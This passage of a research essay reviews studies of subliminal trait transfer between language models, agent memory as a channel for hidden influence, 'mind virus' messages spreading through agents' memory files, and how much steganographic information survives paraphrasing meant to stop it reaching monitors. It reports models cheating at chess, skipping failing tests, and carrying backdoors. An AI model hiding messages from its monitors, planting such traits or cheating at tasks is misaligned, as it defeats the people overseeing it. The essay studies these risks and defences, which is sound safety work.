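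Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their tests, transfer rose with LoRA's rank and then fell. For wolves, it peaked at 50.4 percent at rank 32 and fell to 10.3 percent at rank 512, close to the model's starting rate. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, and Blank and colleagues saw the same result in three models. They found that the effect also needed an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

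Feng repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and reached a different conclusion. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait too. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples, but they succeeded with more, and full fine-tuning kept improving up to a million. Variety mattered more than repetition, since 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples transferred the trait less than two passes over 25,800 different ones. Feng discarded students that could no longer write a coherent story, so the results don't come from models that training had broken.

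The usual way of measuring transfer may also have hidden some of it. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand training steps, then suddenly began to do so often. The probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but the sampling software ignores very unlikely words, so the early increase didn't show up in the student's answers.

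Experiments on other models support Feng. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary. Kim and Choi also trained all parameters without an adaptive optimizer, using the larger Qwen3-4B, but the effect was tiny. In their main comparison, the odds of choosing a raven over a snail differed by at most about 4 percent between students whose teachers favored ravens and students whose teachers favored snails.

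Number lists can carry a preference from a teacher to a student with a different base model, but the effect is usually too small to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number lists and counted how many preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

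Nief and colleagues also found that how often a student shows the trait depends on the system prompt. The dispute over LoRA does not affect this finding, because Feng did not vary the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on wolf numbers with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers with the same prompt, 13.0 percent without a system prompt, and 0.9 percent with Qwen's default prompt. Training seems to attach the trait to particular words in the prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, applying LoRA's correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer mostly disappeared when they reworded the prompts or mixed data from several teachers.

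This fragility may not protect an agent much, because its developer is likely to use similar system prompts in training and deployment, and transfer is usually strongest when those prompts match.

### More than favorite animals

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated text can pass on traits more complex than a love of owls, which is harmless and can be produced with a one-line prompt. They taught one teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary task that no model could have known beforehand. A second teacher learned to count letters. A third learned a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. It answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. They also steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the record of the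 board.

Instead of this material, the students trained on number lists, word lists or answers to everyday requests, depending on the experiment. Filters removed text related to the two taught skills.

| Trait | Student | Comparison | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network | 38% of variance explained | 27% for a simple linear formula, 92% for the teacher | Teacher's probabilities |
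| Counting letters | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training, 95.2% for the teacher | Text only |
| French after a female name | 23.5% of such prompts | 0% after a male name | Teacher's probabilities |
| French after a female name, larger dataset | 17.0% of such prompts at best | 0% after a male name | Text only |
| Cheating at chess | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training | Teacher's probabilities |

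In three of these cases, the student saw the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at every position, whereas an agent's stored note contains only the tokens the writer chose. With text alone, the student in the random-network task explained none of the variance, although it did learn to answer with four whole numbers every time. The original model had done so in only 3 of 3,000 attempts. The backdoor did transfer through text alone, but only after about 3.4 million number lists. One agent is unlikely to write that many notes, though a company could collect them from many users.

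Letter counting is closer to what could happen with memory. The student needed only 11,000 ordinary answers, which strengthened a skill the model already had in a weak form. A student trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same requests did not improve, and neither did a student from another model family. The highest score came from an unusual version of LoRA that changes only some layers. With LoRA on all layers, accuracy still rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent.

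The chess result is the closest to misbehavior by a real agent, since the student cheated while using tools on a task. Training on numbers in general does not explain the cheating, because students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games. But the experiment used the teacher's probabilities, so it does not show that stored text alone could have the same effect.

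The theories don't fully explain these results. Dubiński and colleagues fitted a steering vector directly to the random-network task, and it did about as well as the student on whole-number inputs. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector explained 11 percent of the variance and the student explained 29 percent, so a single vector in one layer doesn't capture everything the student learned. Syla and Li suggest that subliminal effects bring out tendencies a model already has. That fits the letter counting but not the random network, whose outputs were new to the model.

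A student may also learn something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". They compared 30 traits at a time, and in 678 of 900 tests some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first in the other 222, compared with about 30 expected by chance. But a developer who tests only for the trait they suspect could easily miss what the student learned. That is one reason to search for unknown traits, as in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

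Traits can also enter or leave a model by routes other than text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a student model trained on number lists and used it as the part of an image generator that processes the user's request. The student's preferred animal then appeared more often in the pictures. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, scored by a judge model, acquired the judge's trait. Cleaning the judge's text would not have prevented this, because the student received only scores.

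### Blocking one channel

If a few tokens carry most of the signal, an obvious defense is to ban them. Kim and Choi tried this with two small models, 16 traits (rare animals and emotions) and six formats, such as numbers or punctuation marks, that contain no ordinary words. They found the character that a biased teacher overused most at a particular position, banned it there, had the teacher write new lists, and repeated this. A teacher biased toward slugs first overused 8 as the second digit. After they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. After the third ban, they found no further excess. Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 102 produced at least one new excess after a ban. None of the 24 runs with neutral system prompts did.

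The trait became more obvious when Kim and Choi imposed a stricter ban, on all digits. A snail-loving teacher filled its number lists with the word "Snail". When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote words that shared only the first two. This is a stress test, since a teacher without digits can't write a list of numbers and an ordinary filter would have thrown these answers away. The trait was easier to block in teachers that had acquired it through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mainly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely everywhere, and banning that fragment left no measurable signal.

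Some of the bias in the numbers makes sense to a person. Across 28 animals, teachers that loved big or fast animals tended to write larger numbers than teachers that loved small or slow ones. But the students did not learn from this pattern. When Kim and Choi resampled the lists so that the raven and snail teachers had the same average first digit, transfer was 104 percent of its previous level. The patterns a reviewer can see and remove may therefore have little to do with what changes the student.

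The bans reduced transfer to students more than the balloon comparison suggests. Students kept 64 percent of the usual transfer when four features were banned and 26 percent when fourteen were. Under the wider ban, the difference between the two teachers' character frequencies was still 81 percent as large as before, so judging the ban by those frequencies would have made it look almost ineffective.

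Kim and Choi also identified a small set of the biased teacher's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and replaced their activity with that of a neutral teacher while the biased teacher wrote ordinary numbers. This cut transfer by about half, while replacing the same number of random heads made no detectable difference. The test covered one pair of animals, one format and one model, and the effect was already small before the intervention. The method also requires access to the teacher's internals, which developers usually lack when they use someone else's model.

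All of Kim and Choi's bans applied while the teacher was writing, so the teacher could immediately choose another token. Stored notes are already finished when someone cleans them, so the writer can't replace a deleted word. However, any other traces of the trait remain in the notes.

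## Does a trait pass to an agent that only reads the text?

Traces that remain in a stored note matter only if they affect a model. Experiments on subliminal learning show that a student model can pick up a trait by training on text with such traces, but they don't show whether an agent would pick it up just by reading the text.

### One reading against thousands of examples

In the invented example, training on 10,000 number lists produced a combined signal about seven times as large as the noise. An agent that loads fifty notes of the same kind would get a signal only half as large as the noise. Loading the same fifty notes in every session doesn't help, because the noise repeats along with the signal.

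Training also has a goal that reading lacks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* treats the standard experiment as a case of context distillation, which means training a model to answer without a certain prompt as it would have answered with it. For requests x and the teacher's answers y, training minimizes

L(θ, s) = average of −log P_θ(y | x, s)

where θ stands for the student's parameters and s for its system prompt. Ordinary training keeps s fixed and changes θ. It is also possible to keep θ fixed and look for the s that fits the data best. In theory, given unlimited and unfiltered data, the best s is the very prompt that gave the teacher its trait.

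The researchers tried this on number lists from Qwen teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In one method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data, along with its earlier guesses and their scores, and proposed better prompts. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal. Another method fitted an artificial prompt to the same data by gradient descent, then had the Qwen model describe that prompt in words. The description named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, although Qwen's parameters never changed. Recovering the trait therefore took optimization over the data, which an agent doesn't perform when it reads its notes.

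However, the test that GPT-5.4-mini failed only roughly measures whether a trait passes through reading. A different model had written the numbers, and GPT-5.4-mini had to describe a prompt rather than state its own preference. A Qwen model that read Qwen's numbers might shift its preference slightly without being able to explain why.

### Numbers and phrasings that push a reader

A text can influence a reader that learns nothing about the writer. In subliminal prompting, a number or word in the prompt shifts a model's answer to an unrelated question. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told Llama-3.1 models that they loved a certain number and measured how likely they were to name each of 18 animals as their favorite. Velmurugan also ran the reverse test, telling the models that they loved an animal and measuring the likelihood of each number. The two sets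 of scores were weakly correlated, averaging 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Two small Qwen models showed no positive correlation.

The numbers had no visible connection with the animals, but the prompts declared a love for the numbers and told the model to let it show in its answers. The numbers also didn't come from a teacher model with a favorite animal. The results therefore concern links between words inside a model, and Velmurugan cautions that they don't identify the mechanism behind transfer in training.

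Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether such a bias can pass from one agent to another. They screened for numbers that made Qwen2.5-7B favor a particular animal. They told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and spread that love, and each agent then talked to the next. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favorite animal, with the messages it had sent or received in its prompt. They dropped the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

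The first agent named a lion 427 times as often as the model did before any conversation, and the sixth agent did so 3.1 times as often, averaged over ten numbers linked to lions. Control conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with that control, the first agent named a lion about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. For three of ten animals, the sixth agent still differed significantly from the control.

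These ratios make the effect sound larger than it is, because the baseline was very low. With the strongest number, the first agent said "lion" at 1,386 times the baseline rate. No rate can exceed 100 percent, so the baseline must have been below 0.08 percent. The sixth agent averaged 3.1 times the baseline, so it said "lion" less than 0.25 percent of the time. The effect on truthfulness was also small. In a chain of three agents, the third agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was 0.4 percentage points lower with numbers chosen to make the model less truthful than with numbers chosen to do the opposite. By comparison, an openly misaligned system prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 78.7 to 63.4 percent.

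A reviewer of those messages would have seen agents praising a number, but not the number's link to lions. The number was also content information, and the experimenters had put it there. An ordinary memory note would contain such a number only by chance or because the writer's trait made it a more likely choice.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, provide stronger evidence that wording alone can steer a reader. They placed a short story before an unrelated moral question and changed only the story's phrasing. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94 percent probability after reading the original six sentences, but "yes" with 99.93 percent probability after reading a particular paraphrase of each one. The odds of a "yes" rose about 22,000-fold, or roughly fivefold per sentence.

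In 16 models, the effects of separate choices were nearly additive on a logarithmic scale, and a simple sum typically explained about three quarters of the variation between random prompts. Prompts found with one model often pushed other models in the same direction, so giving the notes to a different model wouldn't reliably prevent the effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe the effect as an analogue of subliminal learning that works through the prompt.

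The stories were unrelated to the questions, but the researchers had tested thousands of prompts to find phrasings that shifted the answers in the same direction. Nothing selects the phrasings in ordinary notes for their effect on a particular decision, so most of their shifts should cancel. If each of 20 sentences shifts the log-odds by the same amount in a random direction, the total is typically √20, or about 4.5, times a single shift, compared with 20 times if they all go the same way. The shifts could cancel less if a writer with a trait prefers phrasings that also move a reader toward that trait. The log-linear account of subliminal learning implies such an effect, but researchers chose the wording in these experiments, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a biased writer's notes.

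### Examples that a model continues

Harmful examples on one topic can make a model misbehave on others, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other topics. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1 percent when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such difference.

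Anyone who read the examples would have seen that the advice was bad, so this was not subliminal transfer. The results do suggest that how software presents memory can matter as much as what the memory contains. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate of misaligned replies rose from 0 to 68 percent. In a separate test, requests to continue the pattern produced misaligned replies 40 to 56 percent of the time, and a system message marking the examples as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero.

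A log of an agent's past sessions looks more like the assistant's earlier answers than like a reference document, and coding agents imitate such logs. In case studies from *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), an agent that received a full record of an earlier task copied commands from it that didn't suit the new task, which caused errors. Short, general lessons from earlier tasks were more useful.

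An experiment in *Shachi* (2025) comes closer to showing an agent's own memory affecting an unrelated task. Agents based on GPT-4o-mini first took part in a simulated social network or economy, then took a test of cognitive biases with their memories intact. Their scores changed in ways that depended on which simulation the memories came from. For example, memories of the social network strengthened the agents' preference for immediate rewards and for their own group. *Shachi* attributes this to the experiences in the memories, such as pressure from the community. If that is right, the content of the memories was responsible. Separating the effect of the content from that of the wording would require a second set of memories that described the same experiences in other words.

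### "Mind Viruses"

The clearest evidence that memory files can carry an influence from agent to agent involves ideas that anyone could read. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on to others. They had a model rewrite candidate messages over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had the idea in its system prompt and could only send messages. At the end, the software warned the other agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them a last turn to write to their memory files. Another model scored each file from 0 to 3 for how clearly it promoted the idea, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those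 based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

The other setting tested whether ideas could persist without the conversation that had spread them. Two agents took ten turns each, then the software wiped their context and kept only their files. An infected agent then met a new agent, and so on for up to ten meetings in a row. Each agent had an ordinary memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which the software inserted into its system prompt. Some messages contained an ideology, while others contained a request for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

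The first agent passed on the action messages in 61 percent of meetings. Among agents infected later, 88 percent had stored the message in SOUL.md, and they infected their partner in 55 percent of meetings. The other 12 percent had stored it in other files and infected their partner in only 17 percent of meetings, mostly because they did not bring it up. An idea keeps spreading if each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, where p is the chance of infection. This threshold is about two agents when p is 55 percent and six when it is 17 percent. A note that software always loads therefore has much more influence than one that an agent has to open. Claude Code's memory has a similar division between its index and its topic files.

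A short warning about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" made agents almost completely immune, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the message. When the researchers tried to spread the messages through posts on an imitation social network, text alone didn't produce a successful chain. They consider the present risk real but limited.

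A warning works here because the agent can recognize instructions to copy a message. It would have nothing to recognize in a slight bias in phrasing, but such a bias would also lack the instructions that helped these ideas persist. The most durable messages included instructions to copy them exactly. Ideologies tended to drift when agents restated them in their own words. For instance, a message about American dominance became one about dependence on Linux infrastructure. A signal that depends on wording would probably fade even faster when restated.

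Wording also affected the open messages. Many of them used mystical language about resonance, echoes and memory. Removing that language while keeping the idea made the harmful messages spread less well on average, though one rewritten message spread better than its original.

### When notes become weights

Agents typically keep what they have learned in logs or databases. Hu and colleagues point out that agents can inspect and edit these records. A developer can also move that memory into a model's weights. One way is to periodically fine-tune the model on collected notes. Another is to train a separate network that reads a document and produces an adapter, a small correction to the weights like those LoRA learns. The agent can then use the information without the document in its prompt.

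The training results apply directly to periodic fine-tuning, where the agent is the student and its earlier version is the teacher. The two normally share a base model, and transfer is strongest when they do. The closest experiment is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). Researchers gave a teacher agent a preference for an unsafe action, recorded the agent doing safe tasks that didn't call for that action, and filtered the records by keyword. A student trained on the remaining records still acquired the preference. In two of the settings, though, the agents only chose a plan and never carried it out.

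Notes pooled from many users could approach the scale of the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which trained a Qwen student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once.

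Notes might carry a weaker signal than these lists because software usually separates notes from the session that produced them. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, a Pythia teacher wrote numbers in response to prompts that contained example numbers. When the examples were removed from the prompts used to train its student, about half of the transfer remained on average. The examples were random and carried no trait, but the student learned more from the teacher's numbers when they appeared in their original context.

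An adapter generated from one document is a less certain case, because the network produces it without training on thousands of texts by the same writer. It might reproduce only the influence the document would have had in a prompt. If it does contain a trait, a test could miss it if the test's prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues found that the words that bring out a trait can appear in either the user's message or the system prompt.

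If a model has trained on a note, further training may increase the note's influence even after someone deletes it. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, often keeps running averages of past updates. According to *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026), these averages can keep adding part of a signal to the weights after its source is gone. Depending on the training that follows, the trait can strengthen, weaken or barely change.

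### The missing experiment

A search found no studies of subliminal transfer through an agent's own memory file. Such a study could use two agents with the same base model. Only one of them tends to skip failing tests, preferably because of fine-tuning, so that no prompt tells it to express the trait. Both agents work on tasks that involve no tests, such as planning trips or sorting documents, and save notes for later sessions. The researchers discard any note that reveals the trait and load the rest into the prompt of an unmodified copy of the model. They then give this copy programming tasks and compare how often it skips a failing test after reading each agent's notes.

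To interpret a null result, the researchers would also need to fine-tune another copy on the same notes. If that copy began to skip tests and the agent that only read them did not, the notes contained a signal too weak to act through a prompt. If neither changed, the notes probably contained little signal. Varying the number of notes from ten to several hundred would show whether a longer memory makes a difference. Recording the model's probability of skipping a test, as well as its actual choices, could reveal small shifts.

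If the reader did change, it might have picked up only the concept behind the trait. Amjith and colleagues point out that most studies use teachers that love an animal, so the results don't show whether the student acquires the preference or just the concept. Using a writer that avoids skipping tests would help separate the two. If its notes also made the reader skip tests more often, they would have passed on the concept without the writer's attitude to it.

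The experiment should also run over many sessions, with each reader adding notes for the next. In the chain that Weckbecker and colleagues tested, the bias weakened with distance from the first agent, but each agent saw only its own conversations. A memory store keeps old notes alongside new ones, so a bias could build up even if each session added little.

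## How much hidden information does paraphrasing remove?

Paraphrasing removes hidden information when the rewriting model replaces the writer's wording with its own. Suppose an agent hid a message in the word choices of the note about the nightly export. Another model restating the note's advice doesn't have access to the message, so it can't use the message to pick the same words. How much of the message gets through depends on how closely the new wording follows the old.

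### Why rewording loses the message

Call the hidden message M, the writer's note T, the rewritten note T′ and the reader's guess at the message M̂. Each depends only on the one before it:

M → T → T′ → M̂

The mutual information I(M; T) measures, in bits, how much knowing the note reduces uncertainty about the message. For any chain of this kind, the data-processing inequality states that

I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; T′) ≤ I(M; T)

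No step can add information about the message, so once the rewriting model has destroyed some of that information, no reader, however capable, can recover it.

Ideally, the rewritten note would depend only on the original's content and the rewriting model's random choices, so no information hidden in the wording would survive. Real models fall short of this because they see the original wording. The export note has ten places where two words would do equally well. If the rewriting model keeps the writer's word half the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, the new word matches the old one 75 percent of the time. A place where the match has probability p carries 1 − H₂(p) bits, where H₂(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. At 75 percent that is 0.19 bits, so the note goes from ten hidden bits to about 1.9. This remaining amount, which can still get through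 after sanitization, is the residual capacity. It would be zero if the model always used the same word from each pair, whichever one the writer chose.

The inequality applies only if the reader has no other source of information about the message. Anthropic's *Dreams* process, for example, writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged. An agent that can still open the old store, or a transcript of the earlier session, could read the message there.

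### Erasing a watermark with random edits

A company can watermark its model's text with a statistical signal that lets the company recognize the text later. Someone trying to remove a watermark is in much the same position as someone sanitizing memory, because neither knows the secret key or the method. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse.

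The attacker makes a small random edit, such as replacing a few words, and keeps it only if the text is still at least as good an answer to the original request. Then the attacker repeats this many times. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality correctly and that each edit has at least some fixed chance, ε_pert, of preserving it. It also assumes that acceptable edits can lead from any good text to any other. A long enough series of edits then "forgets" where it began, and the final text has almost nothing to do with the secret key. The watermark detector will flag it about as often as it flags innocent text. If that false-positive rate is ε_pos, the attack succeeds with a probability of about

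(1 − ε_pos)/2

The number of attempted edits is at most proportional to t/ε_pert, where t is the number of accepted edits needed to remove the influence of the starting text. The attack succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 45 percent when the false-positive rate ε_pos is 10 percent. The probability is halved because this version of the theorem assumes connecting edits only among texts of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to worse texts brings the probability close to 1 − ε_pos.

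Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using a small model to replace phrases and another to check the result. Average detection scores fell below the usual threshold, and GPT-4 judged the edited texts only slightly worse.

The attack in the theorem has to preserve a text's quality but not its meaning, so the theorem implies less about memory. An attacker can replace a watermarked essay with any other essay that would get the same grade. But a model rewriting an agent's notes has to keep the facts, so it can't replace advice about the nightly export with equally good advice about something else. The proof carries over only if a series of small edits can still turn any note with those facts into any other, without changing the facts along the way. Even then, it would cover only information hidden in the wording.

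The assumptions are also doubtful in practice. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) edited texts up to 1,000 times and then asked language models which of two originals each had come from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77 percent against human ratings. The editing removed the watermark in 26 percent of cases on average, or about 10 percent when counting only texts that people considered as good as the original.

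The tracing test is weaker evidence than it looks, because essays on the same topic make different points, and an edited essay can keep its original points after the watermark is gone. The low removal rates matter more. The watermarks in this study convey only one bit, whether the signal is present, and spread it over several hundred words. Two of the three also tie the signal to the meaning of the text so that it survives paraphrasing. A signal in an agent's notes that selects between two behaviors would also need only one bit.

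### Roger and Greenblatt's measurement

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) first measured how many bits survive a paraphrase. One model answered a request while hiding a random string of bits in its answer. A second model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding method tried to recover the string. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers to check that neither the hiding nor the paraphrasing had made them much worse. The requests were 256 everyday instructions and 254 mathematics problems. The decoder received the text as input and did not train on it, so the results concern notes that a model reads in a prompt.

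Models at the time were poor at hiding information on their own, so Roger and Greenblatt built the encoders and decoders as programs that could call a model as often as necessary. They adapted two of the methods from watermarks and wrote prompts for the other four. If little hidden information survived paraphrasing even with these methods, a model that had to invent its own would probably do no better. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this may not hold for advanced models, because long reinforcement learning could lead a model to exploit irregularities in language that people haven't noticed.

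In most of the experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased answers written by the stronger GPT-4. The paraphrasing model should be weaker than the writer because a model that can read a hidden message can also deliberately preserve it. A weaker model can still keep much of an answer's quality, since paraphrasing an answer is often easier than composing one. But it may leave unchanged what it doesn't understand. For example, if it can't tell whether two steps in a program have to come in a certain order, it has to keep the order it was given.

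A rewriting model also has to rephrase everything, including passages that look innocent. Suppose it changes only what it flags as suspicious, and that it and the reader each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently. The message gets through when the reader detects it and the rewriting model doesn't, so on average about nq(1 − q) bits survive. For a 30-bit message that each detects half the time, that is 7.5 bits. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the hidden message was the strange name of an invented town, and GPT-3.5-Turbo copied the name into its version of the story.

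They tested two kinds of instruction. In plain paraphrasing, the model must change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. In context-aware paraphrasing, it also gets the original request and must keep only what is relevant to that request. This gives the model a reason to drop odd details, but might also lead it to ignore the answer and write its own. That didn't happen on the mathematics problems, where GPT-3.5-Turbo's context-aware paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of the advantage those answers had over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own.

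Context-aware paraphrasing is harder to apply to memory, because an agent saves a note before anyone knows which requests the note will be used for. A developer could tell the rewriting model what the memory store is for, but not which details a future session will need. The model could therefore drop details that make the note useful, and keeping everything to avoid this would amount to plain paraphrasing.

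### Counting the bits that get through

Let n be the length of the hidden message in bits, and f the fraction of messages that the decoder recovers without a single error. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

This treats every failure as complete. If the decoder doesn't get the whole message right, the formula assumes that all 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages are equally likely. Perfect recovery gives C = n, and random guessing gives C = 0. For four-bit messages that come through half the time,

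C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5) ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05

The result is less than two bits, half of the four, because the reader can't tell which half of the messages are wrong. The formula also counts a partly right message as wrong, so it underestimates the true capacity. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and concluded that the choice of estimate made little difference to their results.

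Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. The average answer was about 750 to 1,300 characters long, depending on the model and type of request, so 2 bits per answer is at most 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure is 3 bits per kilobyte, provided the paraphrasing is context-aware and developers penalize abnormal-looking answers.

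Even if an average of only 2 bits per answer gets through, a long message can occasionally arrive complete. Only two methods got more than 1 bit per answer through, and both used 30-bit messages. By the formula, an average of 2 bits at that length means about 8 percent of the messages arrived complete. A writer that leaves many notes might need only one to succeed, although the reader would have to recognize which one did.

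How much paraphrasing lowered quality depended on the task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased answers to everyday requests, and the answers contained no hidden message, their quality score fell by 8 percent. On the mathematics problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. But the judge scored only how good the reasoning seemed, not whether the final answer was correct. In one published example, the original answer to a card problem is 1/20 and the paraphrase gives 1/208. Both are wrong, and nothing in the paraphrase indicates the change. A similar error in a memory note, such as an altered file path or time limit, could matter far more than clumsy prose.

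At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output added 5 percent to the cost. It also made each answer take 50 percent longer, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. The delay matters less for memory, since software can rewrite notes between sessions, as Codex already does.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo date from 2023, and both the models that write text and the models that paraphrase it have improved a great deal since then. Later measurements of the hidden capacity left after paraphrasing range from almost none to several times Roger and Greenblatt's figure, depending on the signal and the paraphrasing method.

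The results most favorable to paraphrasing come from watermarks that carry a message, such as a user's ID. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) hid 32 bits in replies of 250 to 350 tokens and had GPT-5-mini paraphrase them. For seven watermarks, a decoder with the secret key then got between 49.8 and 50.9 percent of the bits right, while guessing would get 50 percent. By the earlier expression, 1 − H₂(p) for each bit, even 50.9 percent amounts to less than a hundredth of a bit of information per reply.

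A full paraphrase removed more hidden information than replacing individual words did. When a program swapped half the words for synonyms, the decoder for the best watermark still got 54.3 percent of the bits right. But these watermarks were fragile to begin with. They were set to a low strength to keep the text natural, and the decoder recovered almost no complete messages after only 10 percent of the words were changed.

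*MirrorMark* (2026) reports a similar test, with 36 bits hidden in 400 tokens and a much older rewriting model, from 2020. After rewriting, the decoders got between 51 and 62 percent of the bits right. If the errors are independent, about 1.6 bits per text survive in the best case, or roughly one bit per kilobyte. That is within Roger and Greenblatt's limit, and suggests that even an old and weak rewriting model can remove most of a signal that depends on exact wording.

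In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 hid a short message in each sentence. The decoder recovered 95.7 percent of the messages before paraphrasing and 54.8 percent afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Using Roger and Greenblatt's formula, Shportko estimates about 39 bits of hidden information per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after, which is nearly five times Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure.

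One likely reason is that models from the same family did the encoding, paraphrasing and decoding, so the paraphrasing model wasn't weaker than the encoding model. Another is that the encoding slightly changed what the sentences suggested, so part of the message was in their meaning, which a faithful paraphrase tends to keep. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) likewise reports that messages carried by concepts survive paraphrasing better than messages carried by keywords, by up to 35.8 percentage points.

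How much paraphrasing removes also depends on the instructions given to the rewriting model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a test of six signals in short summaries, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. Each signal carried one bit, and the researchers had trained a model to write and read it. An instruction to standardize the style but keep every detail failed to remove five of the six. A more aggressive instruction removed more, but it also damaged information relevant to the decision in 12 to 24 percent of the summaries. The rewriting model was again no weaker than the writer, since both had the same base model.

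This also weakens the evidence from Roger's scratchpad experiment, where a model learned about equally well from original and paraphrased reasoning. The mild instruction was adapted from the one Roger used. The pessimistic estimate for that experiment assumed that paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the links in a possible code. If it broke hardly any, a code would have survived paraphrasing, and equal accuracy would be little evidence about whether one existed. However, the six signals were deliberately constructed, and only some of them resemble anything a model might develop while solving mathematics problems.

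The same researchers trained a small rewriting model to reduce the difference between what the intended reader and a monitor could learn from a text. The model nearly eliminated the difference, mainly by putting the hidden information into words that the monitor could understand, while the reader could still use it. For agent memory, this could be better than deleting the information, because a reviewer would see what the note had been conveying. But the training required a reader known to use the code, which the developer of an ordinary agent doesn't have.

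### Sixty bits in a memory file

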